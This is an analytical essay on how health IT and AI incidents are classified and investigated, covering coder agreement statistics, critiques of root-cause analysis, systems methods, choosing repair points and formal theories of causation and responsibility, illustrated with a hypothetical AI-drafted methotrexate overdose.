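In Sweden, the manufacturer of a health IT system must investigate the incidents that health professionals report. In *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*, Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023) could therefore classify the same incidents before and after investigation. They obtained 38 reports and excluded one that did not concern health IT. Two coders independently classified the reporter's description of each incident, and then the manufacturer's findings.

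The coders decided, among other things, whether the contributing factor was human or technical. They agreed closely both times, with a kappa of 0.86 before the investigation and 0.85 after it. These figures alone would have been good reason to trust either set of labels.

But the two sets were very different. The coders could assign a label at both stages for 32 incidents, and the label changed in 15 of them. Eight changed from technical to human, six from human to technical, and one from human to both. The paper describes this as "over two-thirds" of the incidents, but 15 out of 32 is 47%.

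The coders first labelled seven of the 32 incidents "human", and none of the seven kept that label unchanged. Excluding the incident that ended up with both labels, the kappa between the first and second labels is −0.28. With only 31 incidents, a negative value could easily be luck, but in this sample the first label predicted the second no better than chance.

In one case, the system had sent a summary containing another patient's information. The manufacturer found that the software had mixed up two messages, although it had looked like somebody's mistake. The reporter could not have seen the software fault, and the coders agreed with one another because they all relied on the reporter's incomplete account.

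A classification is reliable if different people produce the same answer, and valid if the answer is right. Two bathroom scales that both read three kilos too heavy are reliable but not valid. An unreliable scheme can't be consistently valid, since two people who give different answers can't both be right, but a reliable one may be wrong every time. More training would not have helped the coders with the mixed-up messages, because they lacked the facts that the manufacturer found.

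The later labels were not necessarily correct either. The manufacturers had better access to the systems, but they also had an interest in the result, and the study had no independent finding to compare with theirs. The changes went in both directions, so the manufacturers were not simply shifting blame to users, but some of their conclusions are debatable. In one example, staff believed that information was missing from a patient's record, and the manufacturer replied that the system withheld it by default to comply with data protection law. The software worked as intended, but a clinician who needed the information and had no sign that the system was hiding it might still call that a fault in the interface.

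Jabin and Pan (2023), in *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, report a kappa of 0.88 for 31 software incidents. They classified each incident using the reporter's description and the manufacturer's conclusion together, and they acknowledge that classifying each separately would have produced different results. The high kappa therefore doesn't show how well investigators would agree at a hospital that has only the reporter's description.

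### Tests of AI incident schemes

Several teams tested schemes for classifying AI incidents in 2025 and 2026. Some of the highest agreement figures come from engineers who classified breakdowns in AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 on 31 incidents, after the team refined its rulebook on a pilot set. The four categories were infrastructure, model configuration, inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93 for root causes, but its raters repeated the labelling several times and adopted the best result, so the figure may overstate their agreement.

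These engineers also had an easier task than hospital investigators would. They had technical records of each breakdown and did not need to decide whether a display had misled somebody or a manager had allowed too little time. When an incident fitted more than one category, the raters in the second study chose the most prominent one.

Agreement was lower in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), where raters judged whether incidents matched a topic that a regulator might want to monitor. The average kappa between two raters was 0.56 for injuries involving automated vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, based on three to six pairs for each topic. A regulator would have to make this judgment before counting causes.

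The source of the reports matters here as much as it did at the Mayo Clinic. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combines 6,297 security incidents from technical advisories and patch notes with 342 from news summaries. According to the study, its counts for the news incidents rest on weaker measurement. News coverage may describe the harm in detail but hardly mention the cause.

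Some schemes also mix causes with consequences. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the categories in AI taxonomies overlap and serve different purposes, so reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Raters can also agree on a less useful classification. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two raters agreed on all 20 incidents, giving a perfect kappa, but both classified invented legal citations by their consequence, legal liability, instead of their cause, the model's hallucination. A developer searching that dataset for model errors would miss the invented citations.

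Testing agreement better would not be difficult. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, measured agreement on a random sample of 150 before the raters discussed their differences. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) refined the instructions for an automated rater and tested them on the same 100 incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

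None of these tests required people to divide the causes of an incident among the model, the interface and the workflow. The closest evidence still comes from health IT and accident research. The figures in the table below are kappas unless marked otherwise. The tasks differ too much for the figures to be ranked.

| Study | What people had to decide | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic study | Main category of a health IT event | 0.69 for staff reports, 0.56 for tickets | After calibration |
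| Smits and colleagues | Number of root causes | 0.45 | Experienced analysts |
| Smits and colleagues | Category of a root cause | 0.70 for main category, 0.63 for subcategory | Experienced analysts |
| Okoniewska and colleagues | Whether care or illness caused a problem | 0.14 to 0.33, then 0.62 to 0.76 | Before and after re-rating |
| Klein and colleagues | Whether an adverse event was preventable | 0.32 | Same committee, two rounds |
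| Jabin and colleagues | Human or technical factor | 0.86 before investigation, 0.85 after | Label changed in 15 of 32 incidents |
| O'Connor | Which of 147 HFACS codes applied | No code chosen by at least half reached 0.6 on O'Connor's index | Trainees, two accidents |
| *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* | How given factors were linked (AcciMap) | Hit rate 0.27 | Factors supplied |
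| Filho and colleagues | Which factors caused a ferry disaster | Overlap of 65% (STAMP), 38% (AcciMap), 8% between methods | Four separate studies |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause of an AI service breakdown | 0.89 | Four categories, after calibration |
| *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* | Root cause of an AI service breakdown | 0.93 | Best of several rounds |
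| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Whether an AI incident matched a topic | 0.56 for vehicle injuries, 0.68 for chatbots | Three to six pairs of raters |

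## Root-cause analysis and its critics

People who investigate the same incident often disagree about which facts were causes. Hospitals usually decide this with a root-cause analysis, a structured inquiry that works backwards from a harmful event to the conditions that led to it. According to *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the method was first used on industrial accidents and is meant to find underlying problems rather than focus on individual mistakes. The Joint Commission has required American hospitals to use it after sentinel events since 1997. The EU's voluntary code for the most capable AI models also calls for root-cause analysis.

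### How an analysis runs

Versions of root-cause analysis differ, but *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, follows a common sequence of four steps. Investigators collect records and interview the people involved, chart the events in order and the conditions behind them, identify the root causes, and recommend actions. A careful organisation adds a fifth step by checking later whether anyone carried out the actions and whether they worked.

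The root-cause analysis team is usually local and has little time. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice at an academic hospital in New York State. Teams of six to eight people, including a quality officer and medical and nursing leaders, met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days.

To get from events to causes, many teams ask "why?" about five times in a row. In the methotrexate case, the timeline runs from the old clinic's mistaken entry to the assistant's draft, the signature, the daily tablets and the hospital admission. A team at the new clinic might start from the end and reason as follows, with the last two answers invented for the example:

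1. Why did the patient take methotrexate every day? The prescription said so.
2. Why did the prescription say so? The clinician signed a draft that said "daily".
3. Why did the clinician sign it? The clinician was running late and did not open the chart.
4. Why was the clinician running late? The clinic had booked too many appointments.
5. Why had it done that? Managers expected the assistant to save more time than it did.

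If the team stops at the third answer, the root cause is a clinician who failed to check; if it continues to the fifth, the root cause is a management decision. At the second answer, the team could instead have asked why the draft said "daily", which would have led to the assistant and the old clinic.

| Where the team stops | Part | Likely action |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician did not open the chart | Workflow | Remind staff to check |
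| The clinic booked too many appointments | Workflow | Book fewer |
| The screen did not show where "daily" came from | Interface | Ask the vendor to show the source |
| The assistant did not query a well-known hazard | Model | Complain to the developer, or change models |
| The old clinic recorded the wrong frequency | Workflow, at another organisation | Ask the old clinic to correct its record |

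Every cause in the table is real, so which one investigators call the root cause depends on where they stop. The usual definition of a root cause, a factor whose removal should prevent recurrence, doesn't settle where to stop. Correcting the record would have protected this patient but not the next one whose record contains a mistake. Longer appointments would make such errors less likely without ruling them out.

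The team could keep all the branches by drawing a causal tree instead of a single chain, but it would still have to decide where each branch ends. Analysts who use such trees agree only moderately on how many root causes there are.

### Why teams stop where they do

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) sets out eight objections to how hospitals use the method. The first is that the name implies one root cause, or at most a few. Techniques such as the five whys make this worse because they favour a simple story in which one thing leads to the next.

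Another objection is that investigators may lack information. They have to reconstruct events from records, staff rotas and interviews, and staff may be unable or unwilling to say what happened. The investigators are often colleagues with little training in accident analysis, working to a deadline of 45 days in the US or 60 in the UK. Such a team can easily stop when its information runs out. At the new clinic, it would probably stop at the signature, the best-documented step.

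Politics can also end the inquiry. Peerally and colleagues write that teams may stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out whatever the organisation thinks it cannot change. Teams may also write reports that protect working relationships or defer to senior staff. Suppliers are particularly difficult because a hospital has no direct control over them, and it may treat a supplier's share of the problem as its own. The same could happen with AI assistants, because a clinic investigating a failure can retrain its clinicians but can't change the vendor's display.

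*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses a case in which there was strong pressure to blame an individual. At the end of a kidney transplant, the surgeon asked for 3,000 units of heparin, which prevents clots, and the anaesthetist gave 30,000 by mistake. The patient bled heavily, lost the new kidney and went back to dialysis. The surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained angrily about incompetence. The patient safety officer tried to look into possible problems with the system, but everyone involved seemed to have already decided that the anaesthetist was to blame.

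Under pressure from the chief medical officer, the head of anaesthesiology dismissed the anaesthetist. The analysis's conclusions concerned only that person, and the hospital changed nothing else, so the next anaesthetist could make the same tenfold dosing error just as easily. The finding that the anaesthetist gave the wrong dose was true, but it established who was accountable without identifying what to repair.

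### Knowing how it ended

Even an investigator under no pressure knows that the patient came to harm, and that knowledge can bias the analysis. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a psychology review that found more than 800 articles on hindsight bias, and notes that safety experts often name this bias as an obstacle in accident investigation.

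Outcome bias is simple to test because researchers can change the ending of a story and nothing else. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners each read six cases with ambiguous diagnoses and marked the trainee's decisions out of ten. Only the last sentence of each case varied. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Marks of 5 or less meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome lowered the average mark for the same reasoning from a clear pass to a borderline one. Supervisors also made more negative comments when the outcome was bad, an average of 2.35 per case compared with 1.80.

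*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports a similar experiment with 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine. In three of four cases, the doctors rated the care significantly lower after a bad outcome than after a good one or when no outcome was given. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had written to show excellent care. One case isn't enough to establish a rule, but outcome bias may matter most when the quality of a decision is debatable, as it usually is in a disputed incident.

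Participants in both experiments judged short written cases on their own and rated quality instead of looking for causes. A team with full records might do better, but it also starts from a known injury, which in the methotrexate case makes "daily" look like an obvious warning. To the clinician it was one word in one of many drafts. An investigator could test how obvious it was by mixing the draft into a batch of ordinary refills and asking other clinicians to review them at normal speed. If most signed it, "failed to check" would be a poor explanation of what went wrong.

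### Finding what you look for

Safety researchers have a saying that what you look for is what you find. Investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen influence which questions they ask, and therefore which causes they find. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, cite research suggesting that root-cause analysis and its supporting frameworks can narrow the range of causes investigators consider or draw attention towards individuals.

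The forms can also limit a team to one kind of cause. At the hospital Kellogg and colleagues studied, each team had to choose one of four verdicts. Two were for care that had fallen below standard, one attributing this to "systems" and the other to an "individual practitioner". A team that thought a bad screen had misled a hurried clinician could not choose a verdict that covered both the system and the clinician.

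Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. Almost every report stated that the investigators had used a systems approach. Yet 47% of the classified contributing factors concerned people, while 19% concerned the organisation and 2% were external to it. Thirty-two investigations identified only factors concerning people, and another 70 identified no contributing factors.

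It is easy to read too much into the 47% figure, because the category includes communication within teams and the patient's condition. Factors specific to individual staff, such as their decisions, made up 17%. People may also actually contribute to many incidents, so the figure alone can't show that investigators were biased.

Investigators' methods are better evidence of the problem. Bowditch and colleagues note that investigators often rely only on interviews and documents, in which individual actions are easy to see. Observation and simulation are less common, although they can show how staff normally do the work. A clinician asked what happened will talk about the signature, while an investigator watching the clinic might notice that nobody opens the chart for routine refills.

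Violation of policy was the most common root cause in Hong Kong's public hospitals, accounting for 30% of the 504 causes that Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) reviewed in *Our first review*. "Violation" properly means a deliberate departure from the rules, but many reports used it for staff who had forgotten a step or not noticed something, and gave no evidence of intent. The investigators had compared what staff did with what the policy required and recorded the difference as the cause.

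### What analyses recommend

Safety specialists often rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Strong actions change the equipment or the process so that the error becomes difficult or impossible, while weak ones ask people to be more careful. The VA developed a widely used version of this ranking, and the table shows part of Kwok and colleagues' adaptation of it.

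| Strength | Examples from the Hong Kong review | Possible action in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Forcing functions, simpler processes, standardised equipment | The software refuses a daily order unless the prescriber enters a cancer-related reason |
| Medium | Software changes, checklists, lighter workloads | The screen shows the source of each dose |
| Weak | Training, warnings, double checks, further study | The clinic reminds staff to open the chart |

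A "forcing function" is a design that prevents a person from continuing until a condition is met. *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter article that defends root-cause analysis, gives a related example of a strong action. After nurses accidentally gave patients fatal doses of concentrated potassium chloride, hospitals eventually removed the vials from their wards, so even a tired nurse could not pick one up there by mistake.

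Few root-cause analyses produce strong recommendations. Kwok and colleagues rated 760 recommendations from 214 analyses and found 2% strong, 15% medium and 82% weak. Training and education made up 61%. When a team blamed staff behaviour, it usually recommended discussing the incident at a meeting or retraining those involved. After one wrong dose of an antibiotic, the team blamed unclear communication without saying what had been unclear, and recommended telling staff about the incident.

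At the American hospital, only 106 of the 302 analyses proposed any solution. The most common recommendations were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise it. The percentages may not be exact, because the paper gives two totals for the recommendations, 731 and 499, and only the second fits its average of 4.7 per analysis.

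The hospital kept reporting objects left inside patients throughout the eight years, even though it analyzed every case. Kellogg and colleagues think weak solutions are the reason, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group, and there might have been more cases without the analyses. They also note that no trial has tested whether root-cause analysis or the solutions it produces prevent harm. The Hong Kong review likewise rated the strength of recommendations but did not track their results.

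Peerally and colleagues describe a case that shows the weakness of the remedy more clearly. A hospital team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during cataract surgery. The analysis found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. None of the hospital's actions kept a second lens out of the room, though the analysis had identified its presence as a cause.

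Some recommendations fail because nobody carries them out. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of the recommendations from root-cause analyses. They add that hospitals often don't tell staff what an analysis found, which discourages the people whose reports these analyses depend on. If the new clinic never told its clinicians about the overdose, they would have less reason to report the next suspicious draft.

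The ranking rests on less evidence than its wide use suggests. Peerally and Dixon-Woods wrote in 2018 that nobody had properly evaluated it in healthcare. Its categories are also debatable. Bowditch and colleagues rated only 43% of recommendations weak, about half the Hong Kong figure, but they counted 250 recommendations to review existing policies as medium. Counting those as weak would have raised the share to 62%.

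### The case for doing it properly

Defenders of root-cause analysis accept most of these findings but blame the way hospitals carry it out. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions calls root-cause analysis probably the most important learning tool available to an organisation with a good safety culture. It describes a hospital that analysed a serious incident at length and made recommendations that should have prevented a second one. When the second incident happened several years later, the hospital had still not fully implemented those recommendations, so it would be odd to blame the analysis.

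In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation proposed a reformed version called RCA2, short for "root cause analyses and actions". According to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, the analysis covers only problems in the system. The organisation defines in advance which acts are blameworthy and handles those in a separate process. James Bagian, a safety specialist cited in the newsletter, adds that this separate process should have to establish the facts afresh, so that people can speak openly to the safety team. The newsletter also recommends that a committee review a list of all unfinished actions each month.

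Under these rules, the heparin analysis could not have ended with the anaesthetist. The hospital might still have dismissed the anaesthetist through the other process, but the safety team would have had to explain why a tenfold overdose was so easy to give. The rules would help less with the methotrexate case, because even if the clinic ran its analysis well, it would lack the vendor's records and have no power over the vendor's product.

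The defence is hard to test because Bowditch and colleagues counted the original and reformed versions of root-cause analysis together. Combined, they were the most common method in the Australian reports, at 39%. The defence also becomes less convincing the longer hospitals struggle to use the method well. If ordinary teams in several countries still can't do so after two decades of practice, the expertise it requires is a practical drawback, even if experts use it successfully.

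### Systems methods

Some critics would replace the search for root causes with methods such as STAMP-CAST and AcciMap, which describe how a whole system allowed the harm. Because STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, an analyst could begin the methotrexate case with the constraint that nobody should prescribe the drug daily for arthritis. The analyst would ask who or what was supposed to enforce that constraint and what information each had. Both the clinician and the vendor's software could have enforced it, but the clinician received no sign that the dose was unverified and the software contained no check. The analyst would also ask whether the vendor had any way to learn that clinicians were signing such drafts, because without that feedback the vendor would have had no reason to add the check.

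The levels of an AcciMap would run from the order screen up through the clinic's management to the regulator. This helps counter the habit of stopping at the person nearest the harm, because an empty upper level shows analysts where to ask more. But they may not have the information to fill it, and they often disagree about the links they draw. Hospitals have also been slow to adopt the method. It was among those suggested in one of the three Australian states, yet investigators used it in only four of the 300 cases.

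*The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports that England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in August 2022 and made it mandatory for NHS trusts from autumn 2023. Under the old rules, every serious incident required further investigation. Trusts may now investigate fewer incidents in more depth. They use a model that covers people, tasks, tools and technology, the physical surroundings, the organisation and the outside environment.

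In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven root-cause reports from an English mental health trust with seven written after the change to systems thinking. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on several standards. The average score for involving patients, families and staff rose from 0.86 to 2, and the average for using a systems approach rose from 1.14 to 2. The average for treating human error as a symptom of a wider problem also rose, from 0.86 to 1.43, but with so few reports that increase could be due to chance.

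The remedies did not become stronger. Administrative measures such as training and policy updates made up 82% of solutions in the old reports and 89% in the new ones. There were also many more of them, about 19 per report compared with eight, which gives staff more to absorb. The comparison is small. The new reports all concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the old ones covered a wider range, and the scoring tool favoured the new approach because it was designed for systems-based reports. These problems make the improvement in scores less impressive, but they don't explain why better-scoring reports still relied on weak remedies.

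England's national investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), reviewed the framework in October 2025. Its report, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, found that staff welcomed the move away from blame but had difficulty using the tools. Many still relied on written statements because they had no time for interviews. Investigations that involved several organisations were difficult to coordinate and often covered only one part of a patient's care. The methotrexate case would have this difficulty because it involves two clinics, a vendor and a developer. NHS England replied that it was already improving training and oversight, and was reviewing the tools with HSSIB.

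Expertise and independence don't guarantee strong remedies either. Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, analysed reports by HSSIB's predecessor, whose investigators were independent of the hospitals and drew on methods such as AcciMap. None of the 39 recommendations was strong; 36 were weak and three were intermediate.

Interviews suggest why. HSSIB consults the national organisations that will receive its recommendations, and investigators said they had softened some because the recipients called them unachievable. One recipient complained that "you haven't demonstrated the business case for it". So investigators who work outside hospitals may still face pressures similar to those inside them. The researchers also mention a more charitable reading, that a national body may be right to recommend policy and leave hospitals to turn it into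 stronger action. But their interviews suggest that this often doesn't happen smoothly.

| Source of recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause analyses in Hong Kong (Kwok and colleagues) | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Mixed methods in Australia (Bowditch and colleagues) | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Root-cause analyses in one English trust (Challinor and colleagues) | 4% | 14% | 82% |
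| Systems-based reports in the same trust (Challinor and colleagues) | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| England's national investigator (Peerally and colleagues, 2026) | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The studies used different versions of the ranking, so small differences between their results mean little. But strong actions are rare in all of them, which lends some support to the defenders of root-cause analysis. If investigators who use other methods also recommend mostly training and policy, root-cause analysis can't be the main reason for weak remedies. The cost of strong remedies and the need for someone else's consent seem at least as important.

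### Naming a repair point

A fuller account of the causes doesn't reliably lead to a better remedy, so an investigation could aim at the remedy directly. It would name the most effective repair point instead of a root cause. This is the place where a change would do most to prevent similar harm, which may not be where the fault arose. Peerally and Dixon-Woods come close to this when they urge investigators to choose the right level of the system for a change and to explain how the change would prevent a recurrence.

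Two Swiss hospitals fixed a methotrexate problem in roughly this way. Karlen, Oertle and colleagues (2015), in *Too frequent low-dose methotrexate prescriptions*, found that doctors at the University Hospital Zurich had mistakenly prescribed too-frequent doses for 14 of the 888 inpatients who took the drug for conditions other than cancer. Five of these errors reached patients, two of whom developed a severe shortage of blood cells. The researchers did not investigate what caused the errors, such as a misread prescription on admission.

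Zurich changed the workflow by having clinical pharmacologists check a daily list of new methotrexate prescriptions and phone the doctor if something was wrong. In eight months they checked 652 prescriptions and stopped two that scheduled doses too often. They also found eight wrong units and three duplicate entries. None of these was dangerous in the short term, but a simple check on frequency could have missed them. The two dosing errors they stopped were potentially severe, even though a double check counts as weak in the Hong Kong ranking.

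The other, smaller hospital had already changed the interface. Its software displayed an alert whenever a doctor prescribed methotrexate outside cancer treatment, stating that the usual schedule was weekly. Errors fell from 2 in 79 patients to 1 in 123, though the researchers acknowledge that the difference could easily be chance, and the alert still let doctors order a daily dose. The study can't show which repair was better, but it does show that hospitals can choose a sensible repair and begin to measure it without first agreeing on a root cause.

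Investigators still need to know the path the error took, because a fix stops only the errors that pass through the step it changes. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), a bulletin from the UK's medicines regulator, reports that overdoses have begun at every stage, including prescribing, dispensing, transfers between services and communication with patients. A block on daily methotrexate orders would stop an AI assistant's bad draft, a copied mistake or a doctor's typing error, but it wouldn't help a patient who misreads the label on a correct prescription.

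Incident reports often leave this path unclear. The FDA received 12 reports between 2010 and 2016 of people taking oral methotrexate at the wrong frequency, two of whom died. The Sentinel Initiative's *Methotrexate medication errors* explains that most reports did not give the root cause, which made it hard to choose a targeted remedy. It would have helped to know whether the word "daily" first appeared on the prescription, on the label or in the patient's understanding, and the regulator did not need the deepest cause to choose a remedy.

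An investigator also has to check whether a safeguard at the repair point has already failed. NABP describes a patient who died after a rehabilitation facility's prescription for 20 mg of methotrexate a week went to the pharmacy as 20 mg a day. The pharmacy's software had a high-dose alert, but the pharmacist could bypass it. A pharmacist and an alert were not enough to prevent this death, though adding either would sound like a good recommendation in the constructed case. A block that requires a cancer-related reason would be stronger, but a hurried clinician might still pick a false reason from the menu.

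The most serious objection to the proposal is that investigators could choose the most convenient repair and call it the most effective. A clinic under pressure to finish its report might name staff training as the best repair point, just as it might once have named carelessness as the root cause. Investigators could make this harder by listing the stronger repairs they rejected and explaining why. If the new clinic wrote that a frequency block would work better than a reminder but that only the vendor could add it, the vendor and other customers could at least act on that information.

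Choosing a repair for convenience could also make the wrong party pay for it. If the clinic hires a pharmacist to catch the assistant's errors, that may be the best repair it can make, but it is then paying for a weakness in a product it bought, and clinics without a pharmacist remain exposed. Peerally and Dixon-Woods argue similarly that a local fix in the heparin case would leave other hospitals relying on individual vigilance. When an assistant has many customers, it is usually better to make the repair in the vendor's software than at any one clinic, because a single change protects every customer.

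A repair can also bring new risks. Clinicians who know that the software blocks daily methotrexate may read the drafts less carefully, and a badly designed block could delay treatment for cancer patients who need the drug more often. A recommendation should therefore include a measure of whether it works. The vendor could count how many orders for daily doses the software blocks and how many clinicians override the block. Regular blocks would show that the original error was still occurring and the repair was containing it.

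A repair point is therefore a better guide to action than a single root cause, but it is a poor substitute for a record of what went wrong. If the clinic's report named only the missing frequency block, the vendor could add it and close the case. The assistant would still accept a dangerous dose from an old record without flagging it, and the next dangerous dose might involve a drug that the software doesn't check.

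## When several parts were each necessary

A full record of an incident usually contains several faults, and the simplest way to find out which mattered is the but-for test. Under this test, a factor was a cause if the harm would not have happened had that factor been different and everything else stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law.

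The answer is often uncertain. In the methotrexate case, a draft that flagged the dose as questionable would probably have stopped the error. It is less clear that opening the chart would have stopped it, because the chart also listed the dose as "daily". The clinician would still have had to notice that the dose came from another clinic, or remember that arthritis patients take the drug weekly. Courts face the same difficulty. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant destroys a tugboat's life preserver before a crewman falls overboard and drowns, and nobody can be sure that anyone would have thrown it in time, or far enough.

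### Where the but-for test fails

Even when all the facts are certain, the test gives the wrong answer if two faults were each enough to cause the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so under the test neither fire caused the damage, a conclusion that courts reject.

The same thing can happen with safeguards. Suppose the vendor left out an alert for daily methotrexate, and the clinic's doctors routinely dismissed every alert. Adding the alert would not have helped, because the clinician would have dismissed it, and a habit of reading alerts would not have helped either, because there was none to read. Each side can truthfully claim that its own fault made no difference. According to the encyclopedia, courts are more lenient about omissions like these than about fires,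 and mostly impose no liability when each omission was enough by itself to cause the harm. An investigator who wants to prevent a recurrence should record both faults, because correcting only one would not prevent it.

One alternative, the NESS test, counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each fire passes because that fire, the house and the dry timber were together enough to burn the house, and would not have been enough without that fire.

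When several faults were each necessary, the but-for test correctly identifies all of them as causes but gives no way to rank them. It also counts remote conditions as causes. For example, according to the encyclopedia, oxygen in the air over England was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. When each wrongdoer's fault was necessary for a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for all of it. This compensates the victim but doesn't help a clinic determine whether the model or the screen mattered more.

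### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to repair the but-for test with a formal definition of "actual causation", the causation of one particular event. An investigator using it lists the facts that could have been different and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. A fact is a cause if changing it while holding some of the others fixed would change the outcome. Versions of the definition differ mainly in which facts the investigator may fix, and at what values.

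Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, lets an investigator testing for a cause hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because holding actual facts fixed never makes the bottle's breaking depend on it.

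Suppose, similarly, that the old clinic's record and a faxed medication list both wrongly said "daily", and the assistant read only the record. The record's mistake is then a cause of the bad draft, but the fax's mistake is not, even though the fax would have led to the same draft. An investigator needs a log of what the assistant retrieved to establish this. More generally, Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that only a fact that differs between two explanations can separate them, such as the side from which a bullet entered a body.

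The definition is less settled when two faults were each sufficient to cause the failure. In the earlier versions, if lightning and an arsonist's match could each have burned down a forest, each is a cause. In the 2015 version, the cause is the two together, and each is only "part of a cause". Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account.

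All these definitions give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number, the *degree of responsibility*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

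The vendor's missing alert and the clinicians' habit of dismissing alerts would each get 1/2. In the methotrexate case, if the draft, the screen and the missing second check were each necessary, each gets 1. These scores are not shares, so they need not add up to 1. They are useful for showing whether the harm would have happened without a given fault, but they can't rank the faults when each was necessary. The measure also ignores how many combinations of factors lead to the harm. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) notes that methods based on the smallest set of changes favour a factor that matters in one combination of three over one that matters in hundreds of combinations of four.

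"Responsibility" here means causal dependence, and Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who held it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person knew or should have known. Building on this idea, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) argue in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that existing methods put too much blame on whoever contributed most to the outcome, and they adjust for what each party could have been expected to know. Under their approach, a clinician who had no sign that the dose was unverified would bear less blame, though the signature would still be just as much a cause.

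Ordinary people also seem to separate causation from blame. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants on average rated the AI system higher than the human as a cause (73 against 60) but blamed them about equally (65 and 62). The ratings varied strongly between three versions of the scenario, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular incident.

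*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter counterfactual, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have taken some action that would have prevented the harm whatever everyone else did. The clinician would be responsible, since refusing to sign would have stopped the prescription. A manager who could have allowed longer appointments would not be, because a clinician with more time might still have signed. Applied to incidents, this definition would tend to assign responsibility to whoever held the final veto. It may be suitable for deciding who could have stopped the harm, but it would clear many of the people who made the harm likely.

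### Putting numbers on three faults

Suppose 100 patients come to clinics like the one in the methotrexate case, all with an old record that wrongly lists the drug as daily. The model fault is that the assistant copies the dose without flagging it. The interface fault is that the screen hides where the dose came from, and the workflow fault is that clinicians are overloaded and nobody double-checks refills. The chances of harm below are invented, and a real investigator would have to estimate them by experiment.

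| Faults present | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Model, interface and workflow | 0.40 |
| Model and interface | 0.08 |
| Model and workflow | 0.10 |
| Model only | 0.02 |
| Any combination without the model fault | 0 |

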